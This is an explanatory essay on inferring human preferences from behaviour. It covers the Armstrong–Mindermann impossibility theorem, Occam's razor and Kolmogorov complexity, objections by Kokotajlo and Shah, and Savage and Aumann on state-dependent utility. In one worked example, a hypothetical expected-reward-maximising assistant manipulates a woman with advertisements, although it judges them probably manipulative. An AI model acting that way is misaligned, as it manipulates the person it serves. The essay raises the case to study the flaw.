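The comparison with Hume is a little loose, because he was concerned with moral conclusions, and whether a woman wants doughnuts seems to be a fact about her. It fits better when somebody intends to act on the inferred reward function, which then becomes a standard for what should happen and for which of her choices were mistakes. The table of lunches doesn't show whether doughnuts on a dry day are a success or a failure. To exclude the anti-greedy pair, the observer has to add an assumption, something like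 "people mostly try to get what they want". Hardly anyone would dispute this, but her lunches provide no evidence for it, since she would eat the same ones if it were false. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that any method for recovering a person's reward function must include some.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The proof can seem unsatisfying because it relies on a planner that ignores its input. Nobody believes people are like that, and a theorem that allows every conceivable planner was bound to allow every reward function. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018, a large machine-learning conference, made a related complaint. The reviewer saw little novelty in the theorem because Everitt and colleagues had already shown that unrestricted corruption makes the true reward unlearnable, and thought that applying their result to planners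 must have taken little work. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the paper's main contribution and asked for more emphasis on it.

There is nothing to dispute in the mathematics. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial and their result unsurprising, because it assumes nothing about the planner. Everitt and colleagues say much the same about their own result, and treat it as a reason to state precisely how the observed reward relates to the true one.

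The objection has limited force because excluding absurd planners does not remove the ambiguity. Every reward function is admissible only if all planners are allowed, but two ordinary planners are enough to make opposite reward functions admissible. For example, a woman who walks past an open café may know it is open and prefer to have lunch elsewhere, or she may think it is shut and prefer to have lunch there. The theorem is therefore best taken as a limit on what behaviour can contribute to inferring preferences, and the practical question is which restrictions on planners are both true and strong enough to be useful.

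### Priors over planners

Nobody approaches another person with an open mind about all conceivable planners. We think some are far more likely than others, and a statistician would express this as a prior, a probability for each planner before seeing the data. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that inference needs one. The probability of the observed policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

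and without the prior $P(p)$ this quantity is undefined. (The formula takes the planner to be independent of the reward function beforehand.)

Treating all planners as equally likely does not help the observer infer her values. Suppose each of the four rewards in the lunch table can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four possible policies to each reward function, so there are $4^{81}$ planners. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners return the policy she follows. Her behaviour is therefore equally probable under all 81 reward functions, and seeing it does not change the observer's beliefs about her values.

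A more informative prior does produce an answer. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer the café or doughnuts, and gives a 10 per cent chance that she believes the café is shut and a 90 per cent chance that she knows it is open. Suppose also that she acts sensibly on what she believes. If she prefers doughnuts, she is certain to walk past the café, and if she prefers the café, she walks past with probability 0.1. After seeing her walk past, the observer should put the probability that she prefers doughnuts at $1/1.1$, or 91 per cent. If the observer had instead given a 50 per cent chance that she believes the café is shut, the result would be only 67 per cent.

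In most statistical problems, such a disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, but here it is permanent. If her belief never changes, both explanations predict every later walk with certainty, so after a thousand lunches one observer still says 91 per cent and the other 67. The answer therefore depends on the prior on planners, and observing more of her behaviour cannot correct that prior if it is wrong.

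The theorem also applies to whatever experience with other people the observer might use to form a prior, because that experience consists of observed behaviour. Asking the woman what she wants is a good idea in practice, but her reply is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about whether she knows what she wants and is willing to say so. A general preference for simple explanations looks more promising because it does not come from observing people.

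### Predicting an agent and helping it

Many uses of inverse reinforcement learning don't seem to need the true reward function. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that people usually use the technique to mimic an agent that does a task well. The reviewer wrote that the usual ways of choosing among reward functions aren't guaranteed to find the true one but still give performance that is close enough. The objection is sound for that purpose, because all admissible pairs reproduce the same policy. Someone who only wants to forecast or imitate the woman's lunches can use any of them, including the degenerate ones.

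Physicists are in this comfortable position all the time. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could ever favour one theory over the other, and it doesn't matter, since both give the same predictions and an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour are equally impossible to separate by observation. But if a machine sets out to maximise those preferences, the choice between them can make an enormous difference. (A reader of the essay added that the angels would also matter to anyone who cared about the welfare of angels.)

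In the lunch example, three helpers can all predict the woman's behaviour perfectly but differ in how they should help her. A helper who accepts $R_\pi$ should bring her café food in the rain and doughnuts on dry days. A helper who accepts $-R_\pi$ should bring doughnuts in the rain and café food on dry days. A helper who accepts the zero reward need not bring anything.

A commenter on the essay gave less artificial examples. In the first, a person drinks a lot of coffee. If they want the coffee, a helper should keep them supplied. If they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it, the helper should help them cut down. The commenter then applied this reasoning to heroin. Someone who has never tried it would probably seem to want it after trying it, so a helper could infer that they already want heroin and are making a mistake by abstaining. That conclusion is horrifying, but it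 fits the behaviour as well as the reasonable one does. To reject it, the helper needs a view about which of the person's actions, before or after the first dose, express what they value.

The problem is worse if the helper can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss advertisements that manipulate people into buying a product, after which a machine naively concludes that they like it. Suppose a woman eats lunch at the café if a helper leaves her alone, but eats doughnuts if the helper first shows her certain advertisements. At least two explanations fit everything she does. One is that she values the café throughout and the advertisements override her judgement. Another is that she is rational throughout, and values the café if she hasn't seen the advertisements and doughnuts if she has.

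Suppose that on the first explanation the café is worth 0.5 to her and doughnuts are worth 0.49, whether or not she has seen the advertisements. On the second, doughnuts are worth 1 once she has seen them. Suppose also that the assistant gives the second explanation only a 5 per cent probability. Leaving her alone is worth 0.5 on either explanation. Showing her the advertisements has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.516, so an assistant that maximises expected reward shows them, even though it assigns a 95 per cent probability to their being manipulation.

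## Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

The assistant that showed the woman advertisements gave one explanation of her behaviour a probability of 5 per cent. Nothing she did could support or correct that figure, so it has to come from somewhere else. Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more credence, is an appealing source, and it helps with other theorems that look just as discouraging. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) grant this in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of their Occam's razor paper, but argue that the razor fails for preferences. They proved part of that argument, and the rest is still open to dispute.

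### Why simplicity usually helps

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Prediction has the same difficulty. Suppose the woman has eaten at the café on each of the last 20 rainy days, and an observer treats every possible sequence of lunches as equally likely. Half of the sequences that fit the record continue with the café on the 21st rainy day and half continue with doughnuts, so the record doesn't help the observer predict her next lunch.

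Hardly anyone reasons like that, because "café whenever it rains" seems a better hypothesis than "café on the first 20 rainy days, then doughnuts". Kolmogorov complexity makes the difference precise. The complexity of an object in a programming language $L$, written $K_L$, is the length in bits of the shortest program in $L$ that outputs the object. The observer can then give each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability proportional to

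$$2^{-K_L(h)},$$

so that every extra bit halves the probability. If the exception for the 21st day takes 10 bits to write, the rule without it starts out $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely, and the observer expects to find her at the café. In 2014 Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed that a prior of this kind also gives some search methods an advantage over others.

The observer does not need to choose the language carefully, because later observations correct a poor choice. Suppose a language favours the wrong rule by 10 bits. If the right rule predicts each lunch with certainty and the wrong one gives it an even chance, each lunch doubles the odds in favour of the right rule, and ten lunches cancel the wrong rule's initial advantage.

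### Reasonable languages

A program can output a planner-reward pair, so pairs have a complexity too. To compare the complexities of different pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann use six basic operations that any ordinary programming language can express in a few symbols.

| Start with | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A pair $(p,R)$ | Run the planner on the reward function | The policy $p(R)$ |
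| A policy $\pi$ | Ignore any reward function and return $\pi$ | The indifferent planner |
| A planner | Attach the zero reward | A pair |
| A policy $\pi$ | Give 1 for following $\pi$ and 0 otherwise | The reward function $R_\pi$ |
| A reward function | Attach the greedy planner | A pair |
| A pair $(p,R)$ | Negate both parts | The pair $(-p,-R)$ |

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Each chain runs the pair's planner on its reward function to get the policy, then builds the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair from that policy as before. Each chain ends in the same degenerate pair whichever compatible pair it starts from.

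None of this takes much code. In Python, the indifferent planner is `lambda R: pi`, which is 12 characters, or 96 bits at 8 bits each. Let $F$ stand for any of the three chains or for negation on its own. A language is $c$-reasonable if

$$K_L(F(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \leq c$$

for every $F$ and every pair $(p,R)$. In words, none of these transformations ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than $c$ bits. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small $c$ has to be before a language counts as reasonable.

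### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

By Proposition 7, if the language is $c$-reasonable, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

To prove it, let $(p,R)$ be the simplest compatible pair and let $m$ be its complexity. The chain for the indifferent pair turns $(p,R)$ into the indifferent pair and adds at most $c$ bits, so the indifferent pair has complexity at most $m + c$. Its complexity is also at least $m$, because it is compatible with the policy and no compatible pair is simpler than $(p,R)$. The same two bounds hold for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

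By Proposition 8, the complexities of $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ differ by at most $c$ bits in a $c$-reasonable language. The definition of $c$-reasonable implies that negating a pair adds at most $c$ bits to its complexity, so $(-p,-R)$ is at most $c$ bits more complex than $(p,R)$. The reverse also holds, because negating $(-p,-R)$ gives back $(p,R)$.

Both proofs are sound, and they hold for people, mice and thermostats. Proposition 8 is more worrying for a helper because it covers every pair, including the endorsed pair, the one most people would accept as a fair account of what the woman wants and where she goes wrong. A helper who acted on the negation of that pair would serve her as badly as possible.

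The proof of Proposition 7 does not require knowing which pair is simplest, so the simplest pair could be the endorsed one, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex.

### What ten bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable if their complexities differ by at most $c$ bits. The prior depends on the difference between two complexities, however large both are, so a difference of ten bits still matters even though the shortest description of a whole human policy would presumably be enormous.

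| Difference in complexity | Prior odds for the simpler pair | Probability, if there are only two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 bits | About 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |

Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much better one pair predicts the behaviour than the other. For a pair and its negation that factor is exactly 1, so

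$$\frac{P(p,R \mid \pi)}{P(-p,-R \mid \pi)} = 2^{\,K_L(-p,-R)\,-\,K_L(p,R)}.$$

Proposition 8 does not make the razor neutral between a reward function and its opposite. With $c = 10$, it allows an observer to start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of one of them, which is 99.9 per cent certainty, and the language determines which one. Learning everything the woman would ever do would not change those odds.

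A woman eats at the café every day. She may value the café at 10 and doughnuts at 4 and pick the option with the higher value, or she may value them at −10 and −4 and pick the lower. In a language whose built-in command is "choose the largest" and whose plain numerals are positive, the first account needs no minus signs. The second needs one to reverse the command and one to reverse the rewards. If each minus sign adds 5 bits, an observer who halves an account's probability for each extra bit concludes at odds of 1,024 to 1 that she likes the café. In a language whose built-in command is "choose the smallest" and in which a plain 10 means a loss of 10, the first account needs the two minus signs instead, and the observer concludes at the same odds that she hates the café and goes there by mistake.

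A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so an object's complexity in one language exceeds its complexity in another by at most the length of a translation program, however complicated the object is. In most of science this limit is enough, because sufficient data will outweigh any fixed number of bits. It doesn't help here, because data never change the odds between compatible pairs, and a translation program can easily be longer than 10 bits.

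Both languages describe the woman's behaviour equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The second seems perverse, and most programmers would choose the first, perhaps because people usually go after things they like. In that case, the observer has added an assumption about the planner through the choice of language.

### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so it can favour absurd explanations. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a short program that simulates a simple universe until creatures in it write a particular person's policy in flaming letters, then copies out the letters. This program might well be shorter than any description of the person's mind. He suggests that a measure that also penalises slow programs would suit finite minds better.

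Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Let $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ be programs for the planner and the reward function, $l$ the length of a program, and $t$ the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. Then

$$Kt_L(p,R) = \min_{\alpha_p,\alpha_R}\left[\,l(\alpha_p) + l(\alpha_R) + \log t(\alpha_p(\alpha_R))\,\right],$$

while $KT_L$ is the same except that it adds the time itself instead of its logarithm. The two treat slow programs very differently. A simulation that runs for $10^{100}$ steps pays a penalty of only 332 bits under $Kt_L$, but a penalty of $10^{100}$ under $KT_L$.

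The indifferent pair does well on both measures. Its planner ignores the reward function, so it takes about as long to run as the policy does. The greedy pair takes longer. To choose from a menu of 30 dishes, the greedy planner computes the reward of each dish, and each time the program for $R_\pi$ recomputes what the woman would order. The policy therefore runs 30 times instead of once, which adds about 4.9 bits under $Kt_L$ and, if one run takes 1,000 steps, 29,000 under $KT_L$.

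Their remedy is to let the planner read the source code of the reward function. The modified planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 for a match". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and returns the answer. Otherwise, it acts as the greedy planner would. It gives the same output as the greedy planner for every reward function, but on $R_\pi$ it takes barely longer to run than the policy itself. Proposition 10 uses this modification to extend the earlier results to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs under both measures, and covers the indifferent pair without it. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, but the construction is simple enough to be convincing. It does depend on what information a planner is allowed to access.

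Other fixes also fail. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still admit mixtures, such as a pair that models a woman as indifferent on rainy days and greedy on dry ones.

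### What remains a conjecture

To show that Occam's razor misleads an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the endorsed pair to be noticeably more complex than its degenerate rivals. They conjecture that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of the endorsed pair is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). A proof is hard to imagine, because nobody has a formal definition of "endorsed" and no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

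They give three reasons for believing the conjecture, and the most substantial is the amount of detail in human error. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases, and people also forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. An endorsed pair has to represent all of this correctly, including the distinction between errors and tastes. In Armstrong's example, being swayed by an irrelevant number when judging a price is a bias, but paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not.

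The first version of the paper turned this into a theorem. It defines a function $B$ that measures how much immediate reward an agent forgoes in each state:

$$B(p,R)(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a).$$

$B$ is 0 in every state for the greedy and indifferent pairs, and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair. For an endorsed pair, it would vary between situations, because people misjudge some prices and forget some appointments. It would vary even for a perfectly rational person, because such a person sometimes gives up a reward now for a larger one later.

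The theorem uses a constant $C$ that bounds the number of bits needed for a few simple programming steps. If $C$ is 50 bits, each degenerate pair is at most $4C$, or 200 bits, more complex than the policy. Adding another 50 bits to a program for the endorsed pair can make it output both the policy and $B$. So if describing the policy and $B$ together takes over 250 bits more than describing the policy alone, the endorsed pair must be over 200 bits more complex than the policy, and therefore more complex than all three degenerate pairs.

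The assumption concerns the bits that remain after the observer has the policy, which may itself contain a great deal of information about $B$. This makes the assumption stronger than it sounds when 250 bits is described as about 31 characters of text, at 8 bits a character, which seems modest for all of human irrationality. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS submission called the assumption strong and unjustified, and suspected that they had chosen the 5 in $5C$ to make the proof work. The reviewer also noted that $C$ had no upper bound and might be large. After reading their response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The final version still presents the claim as a conjecture.

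Their next reason is that judgements about rationality are contingent. They cite Joan Miller's 1984 research, which compared how people in different cultures explain everyday behaviour. If the line between a mistake and a preference depends partly on the history of a species or a culture, a short general rule is unlikely to reproduce it. This is plausible, but it makes the conjecture less definite, since different cultures might endorse different pairs.

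They also point out that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates what people want from how they go wrong, and have not found one. Armstrong thinks people underestimate the difficulty because they are so good at reading other minds that splitting behaviour into wants and errors feels easy. Writing a program with that ability is harder, and the program's length would count towards the complexity of the endorsed pair.

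### Could the endorsed pair be the simplest?

Kokotajlo's main objection starts from the possibility, left open by Proposition 7, that the endorsed pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy in some form. If so, its shortest program would contain the endorsed planner and reward function, plus the few bits of code that disguise them. A search through programs in order of length would then reach the endorsed pair first.

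A toy case shows that the simplest explanation can be the right one. Suppose a woman wants to spend as little as possible on lunch but reads every 7 as a 1. Given a choice between a £5 lunch and a £7 lunch, she buys the £7 one. Across thousands of menus, the shortest description of her behaviour may well be "reads 7 as 1 and buys whatever looks cheaper", which describes both a preference and a bias. The greedy pair has to include the same rule and add a reward for following it, so it is longer.

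Kokotajlo argues that the reasons for Conjecture 9 don't count against this possibility. The complexity of the endorsed pair proves little, because any program that generates human behaviour will be complicated, and what matters is whether some other program is shorter. A pair also doesn't have to be more complex than the policy just because it contains more information. For example, a short program that prints the first million digits of the square root of two contains a rule for continuing, which the printout lacks. But the printout need not be simpler than the program, because its complexity is by definition the length of the shortest program that prints it. The long search for a simple rule doesn't count against the possibility either, since physicists haven't finished their own search.

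Kokotajlo also argues that if Armstrong and Mindermann's argument showed that simplicity can't find human preferences, it would equally show that simplicity can't find the laws of nature. Physicists explain the complete history of the universe, $E$, by a pair consisting of initial conditions and laws. One degenerate rival has empty initial conditions and a single law, "$E$ happens". Another has $E$ as the initial conditions and laws that do nothing. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, both are within a few bits of the simplest pair. A physicist who accepted the law "$E$ happens" would also give absurd answers to "what if" questions, because under that law changing the initial conditions would not change history.

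In reply, Armstrong grants that the claim about degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim that the endorsed pair is more complex. He does not accept the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict what happens, even in circumstances that never arise. He thinks this corresponds to finding the policy, which already covers every circumstance, and that splitting the policy into planner and reward is a further task with no counterpart in physics. Kokotajlo answers that physicists would want separate laws and initial conditions even if they knew the result of every experiment.

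Another participant in the discussion identified what seems the most important difference between physical laws and planners. The same laws operate at every moment and in every laboratory, so a history contains an enormous number of cases in which they turn one state into another. Experimenters can also vary the starting state and observe the result, whereas behaviour shows a planner's output for only one reward function. Physicists can therefore test much of what they say about laws, but nobody can test claims about what the woman would do if she wanted something else. Still, the comparison shows that closeness to the minimum complexity is not a defect in itself. Good theories in every field have degenerate rivals of similar complexity, and these do no harm as long as there is some reason to reject them other than a difference of a few bits.

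The same holds for negation. Kokotajlo observes that a physicist could reverse two parts of any theory so that the changes cancel out, yet nobody concludes that Occam's razor is useless in physics. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, and it would matter as little as the invisible angels do. But the sign of the reward function matters a great deal to a helper, because a helper that got it wrong would work against the person it was trying to help.

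### The missing bits

Armstrong's defence of Conjecture 9 relies on the function $B$. A program for the endorsed pair yields both the policy and $B$, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that yields both. He compares this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into one picture plus a large and partly unrelated second picture has to be bigger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone. Kokotajlo replies that this assumes the pictures are unrelated.

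A standard identity in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity shows exactly where they disagree. Up to a small constant,

$$K_L(\pi, B) = K_L(\pi) + K_L(B \mid \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of further bits needed to produce $B$ from that program. If the shortest program consists of the endorsed planner and reward function, as Kokotajlo supposes, the last term is small, since a brief instruction can read off $B$. Armstrong accepts that this is possible. He considers it unlikely, because nobody has found a simple way of getting from a policy to its biases. That is rather weak evidence, given that nobody has had the shortest program for a human policy to look at.

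Armstrong later restated the point more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy, so an observer has to add information to infer them. A reader questioned this, since behaviour contains a lot of detail unrelated to preferences. The reply in the same discussion was that full rationality, with people always doing what they want, explains all of human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that involves biases. The woman who misreads sevens is a counterexample to that reply. Treating her as fully rational makes the planner simpler, but the rule about sevens then has to go into her reward function, so the explanation as a whole is no simpler.

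An example in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) supports the argument better. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have every reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Suppose the person bids £3 for milk chocolate and £1 for dark. They may value the chocolates at those amounts, or they may value milk at £1 and dark at £3 but have mixed up the wrappers. The bids don't show which is true, and it takes one more bit of information to decide. In general, if $n$ equally good programs generate the policy, it takes $\log_2 n$ bits to specify which one is meant.

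### Many near-equal explanations

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argues that if $N$ decompositions have roughly the same complexity and only one is right, the chance that the right one is the simplest is about $1/N$. This argument would fail if simpler explanations were more likely to be right. Shah finds that idea appealing for the laws of physics, given unlimited data, but thinks it is plainly false for planners and rewards.

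The misread sevens show why there are so many alternatives. If we move the rule about sevens from the planner into the reward function, the woman reads prices perfectly but wants the lunch that would be cheapest if every 7 were a 1, perhaps because she likes sevens. The program has the same parts in a different arrangement, so there is no reason for it to be longer. The difference matters to a helper, who should buy her the £5 lunch if she misreads prices and the £7 lunch if she likes sevens. New glasses would not settle which is true, and neither did the café's sign. Every quirk in a person's behaviour can be placed in either the planner or the reward function, so ten independent quirks give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, decompositions.

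Kokotajlo replies to Shah that similar complexity is not the same complexity. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory makes it longer, so a search for the shortest theory will never choose the twisted version. This is right about twists but doesn't apply to the sevens, where the alternative adds nothing. An observer who weighs all the explanations, as the prior $2^{-K}$ requires, must also count the longer ones. If the endorsed pair is the simplest and has 1,000 rivals, the observer must still give those rivals some weight.

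| Extra length of each rival | Combined weight of the rivals, relative to the endorsed pair | Probability of the endorsed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 bits | 125 | 0.8% |
| 10 bits | 0.98 | 51% |
| 20 bits | 0.001 | 99.9% |

So Shah's conclusion holds if the rivals are within a few bits of the endorsed pair in length, and fails if each is 20 bits longer. Rivals that would lead a helper to act the same way as the endorsed pair are harmless, so the relevant number could be smaller than $N$. Nobody knows the differences in length for a human, and they would change with the programming language.

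People's remarks about their own rationality do not remove the degenerate pairs from the list, because remarks are behaviour too. Armstrong made this point in reply to another participant in the discussion, who had suggested that remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now" are evidence about the decomposition itself and exclude those pairs. Under the greedy pair, making the remark is just another action that earns her a reward.

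Conjecture 9 remains unproved, and Kokotajlo is right that the published reasons for it are not strong. Even if it were false, a helper would gain little. The endorsed pair would be the simplest, or nearly so, in some languages, but in others a short change of notation could make its negation or a rearranged version simpler. The helper would still have to choose a language, and the woman's behaviour gives no grounds for choosing one. Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the simplest program for a person probably has many components, and people could argue endlessly about which of them a helper should be faithful to.

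Occam's razor is more useful once the observer has assumed something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that simplicity helps when combined with normative assumptions. For example, if an observer takes anger as a sign that something has gone against a person's wishes, it is simpler to suppose that most outbursts mean much the same thing than to interpret each one separately. Kokotajlo gives the case of someone who claims to care about the poor but donates little, donates conspicuously, and picks ineffective charities. "Wants to help the poor" fits this behaviour only with a separate excuse for each failing, whereas "wants to look like someone who helps the poor" fits without any. This comparison counts against the donor's sincerity only if the observer assumes that the donor is reasonably competent at getting what they want. Otherwise, the donor may care a great deal about the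 poor and be very bad at giving.

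## Separating beliefs from values

A donor who picks ineffective charities may be reasoning well from a false belief about which charities do the most good. If so, he acts correctly on his beliefs, unlike someone who gives in to temptation or misreads prices. Even in this seemingly easier case, where an agent's beliefs are coherent and it always takes the best option given them, its choices don't show which part of its behaviour comes from its beliefs and which from its values.

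Suppose the woman is leaving for lunch and does not mind whether she takes an umbrella. Carrying it has a disutility of 2 whether or not it rains, and without it she gets soaked if it rains. If she thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent, a soaking must have a disutility of 10, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, a soaking must have a disutility of only 4. Any belief $p$ above zero fits her indifference, as long as the disutility of a soaking is $2/p$.

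The difference matters to a helper who is better informed than she is. Suppose the helper has a reliable forecast of a 35 per cent chance of rain. If a soaking is a loss of 10 to her, her expected loss without the umbrella is 3.5, so the helper should hand it to her. If a soaking is a loss of only 4, the expected loss is 1.4, which is less than the bother of carrying the umbrella, so the helper should leave it at home. To improve on her decision, the helper must replace her beliefs and keep her values, but her indifference doesn't reveal either.

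### Measuring beliefs with bets

Observing more of her choices seems to solve the problem. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. If she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, she won't care which she gets, and if she thinks it is 20 per cent, she will bet on dry weather.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey turned this idea into a general method in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He started with an event that the agent considers as likely as not and does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the woman prefers the café to doughnuts, but is indifferent between "café if heads, doughnuts if tails" and the same bet with the prizes swapped. She must then think heads and tails equally likely, so we can use the coin to measure her values. Let the café be worth 10 and doughnuts 4. If a sandwich for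 certain is as good to her as tossing the coin for café or doughnuts, it is worth 7, and if soup is as good as tossing for sandwich or doughnuts, it is worth 5.5. We can then use these values to measure her beliefs. If soup is as good to her as "café if it rains, doughnuts if it doesn't", then $10p + 4(1-p) = 5.5$, so she thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem about an agent that ranks acts, where an act specifies an outcome for every state the world might be in. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) represent the agent as maximising expected utility. Results of this kind, called representation theorems, seem to show that a coherent agent's choices reveal both its beliefs and its values.

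Both methods assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. The last equation uses 10 for the café lunch, which is the value the woman gave it when the weather was not in question. If she enjoys the café more when it's raining, the equation gives the wrong belief. Utility that varies with the state is called state-dependent.

### Rescaling beliefs and utilities

Without that assumption, the observer can attribute different beliefs to the woman and adjust her utilities to compensate. Suppose she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. The observer can lower the chance of rain to 20 per cent and raise the chance of dry weather to 80 per cent, then multiply all her utilities in the rain by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and all her utilities in dry weather by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

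| Chance of rain | Cost of umbrella in rain | Cost of umbrella when dry | Cost of a soaking | Expected cost with umbrella | Expected cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The expected utility of every other act also stays the same. In general, if $u(x,s)$ is the utility of outcome $x$ in state $s$,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x_s,s) = \sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(x_s,s)\right],$$

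where $x_s$ is the outcome of the act in state $s$, and $p'$ can be any probability function that gives some chance to every state. The bets on rain therefore no longer help. On the rescaled account she thinks rain is much less likely than dry weather, but £10 matters four times as much to her when it rains, so she is still indifferent between the two bets.

Savage's axioms require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. If she prefers £10 to £5 when it is dry, she must also prefer it when it rains, and an observer can check this by offering her suitable bets. But multiplying the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the rescaled account also meets this requirement. An observer therefore can't tell from her bets whether the extra £5 matters four times as much to her when it rains as when it is dry.

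Watching her respond to evidence doesn't help either. Suppose she sees dark clouds that are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. If she started at 50 per cent, Bayes' rule takes her to 75 per cent, and if she started at 20 per cent, to about 43. On both accounts, the expected cost of leaving the umbrella is now 1.5 times the cost of taking it, so she takes it. A forecast of 35 per cent would separate the accounts if she adopted it as her own belief. She would then leave the umbrella if the upper row of the table is right and take it if the lower row is. But the observer has to know that she trusts the forecast completely, which is an assumption about her planner.

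Assuming that money has a constant value doesn't separate an agent's beliefs from her values, because the probabilities we infer depend on which currency we treat as constant, and her bets can't show which choice is right. *State-Dependent Utilities* discusses equivalent representations of the same preferences that treat different acts as constant, and exchange rates show how this can happen. Suppose a pound will buy \$1.50 if the government wins an election and \$1 if it loses. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 if the government wins and one that pays £100 if it loses. If pounds have a constant value to her, she gives the government a 50 per cent chance of winning. But in dollars, the same bets pay \$150 and \$100. If dollars have the constant value, then $150p = 100(1-p)$, and she gives the government only a 40 per cent chance.

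### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The economist Robert Aumann raised the objection in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. He imagined a man whose life would be worth much less without his wife. She needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks her chance of surviving it is one half. Someone offers him a choice between \$100 if she survives and \$100 if a coin lands heads. He may well bet on his wife, because the money would do him little good if she died.

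Suppose that \$100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.2 if she dies. The bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A lottery ticket that pays \$100 with probability $r$, whatever happens to her, is worth $r(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.6r$. He is indifferent between the two when $r$ is 0.83. An observer who assumes that \$100 is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies will conclude that he is 83 per cent sure she will survive. His other bets on money will not reveal the mistake, because someone who was that sure, and did value money equally in both cases, would make the same bets.

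Savage replied later that month. He accepted that the difficulty was real and suggested describing outcomes more fully, so that the man's circumstances, including whether his wife is alive, become part of the outcome. An outcome described this fully could have the same value in every state. But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank acts that combine any outcome with any state, including an act that gives the man a happy life with his wife in the state where the operation kills her. Savage was willing to accept such oddities, and gave the example that he would not mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. He accepted them because he regarded his theory as a framework into which one could fit many decisions with a certain amount of pushing and pulling.

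Savage's reply is a reasonable defence if the theory is meant to help people think through their own decisions, because the man can ask himself how he would feel about strange combinations. But an observer can't offer him one and watch what he does, so the observer can't get the missing information from his behaviour and has to rely on what he imagines he would feel.

Later proposals separate beliefs from values in other ways. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique when utility depends on events, and give an economic reason for choosing one set of them. *State-Dependent Utilities* proves that a unique state-dependent utility can be derived from hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of nature. Jacques Drèze, whose essay on state-dependent preferences includes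 Aumann's letter as an appendix, studied agents who can influence which state comes about.

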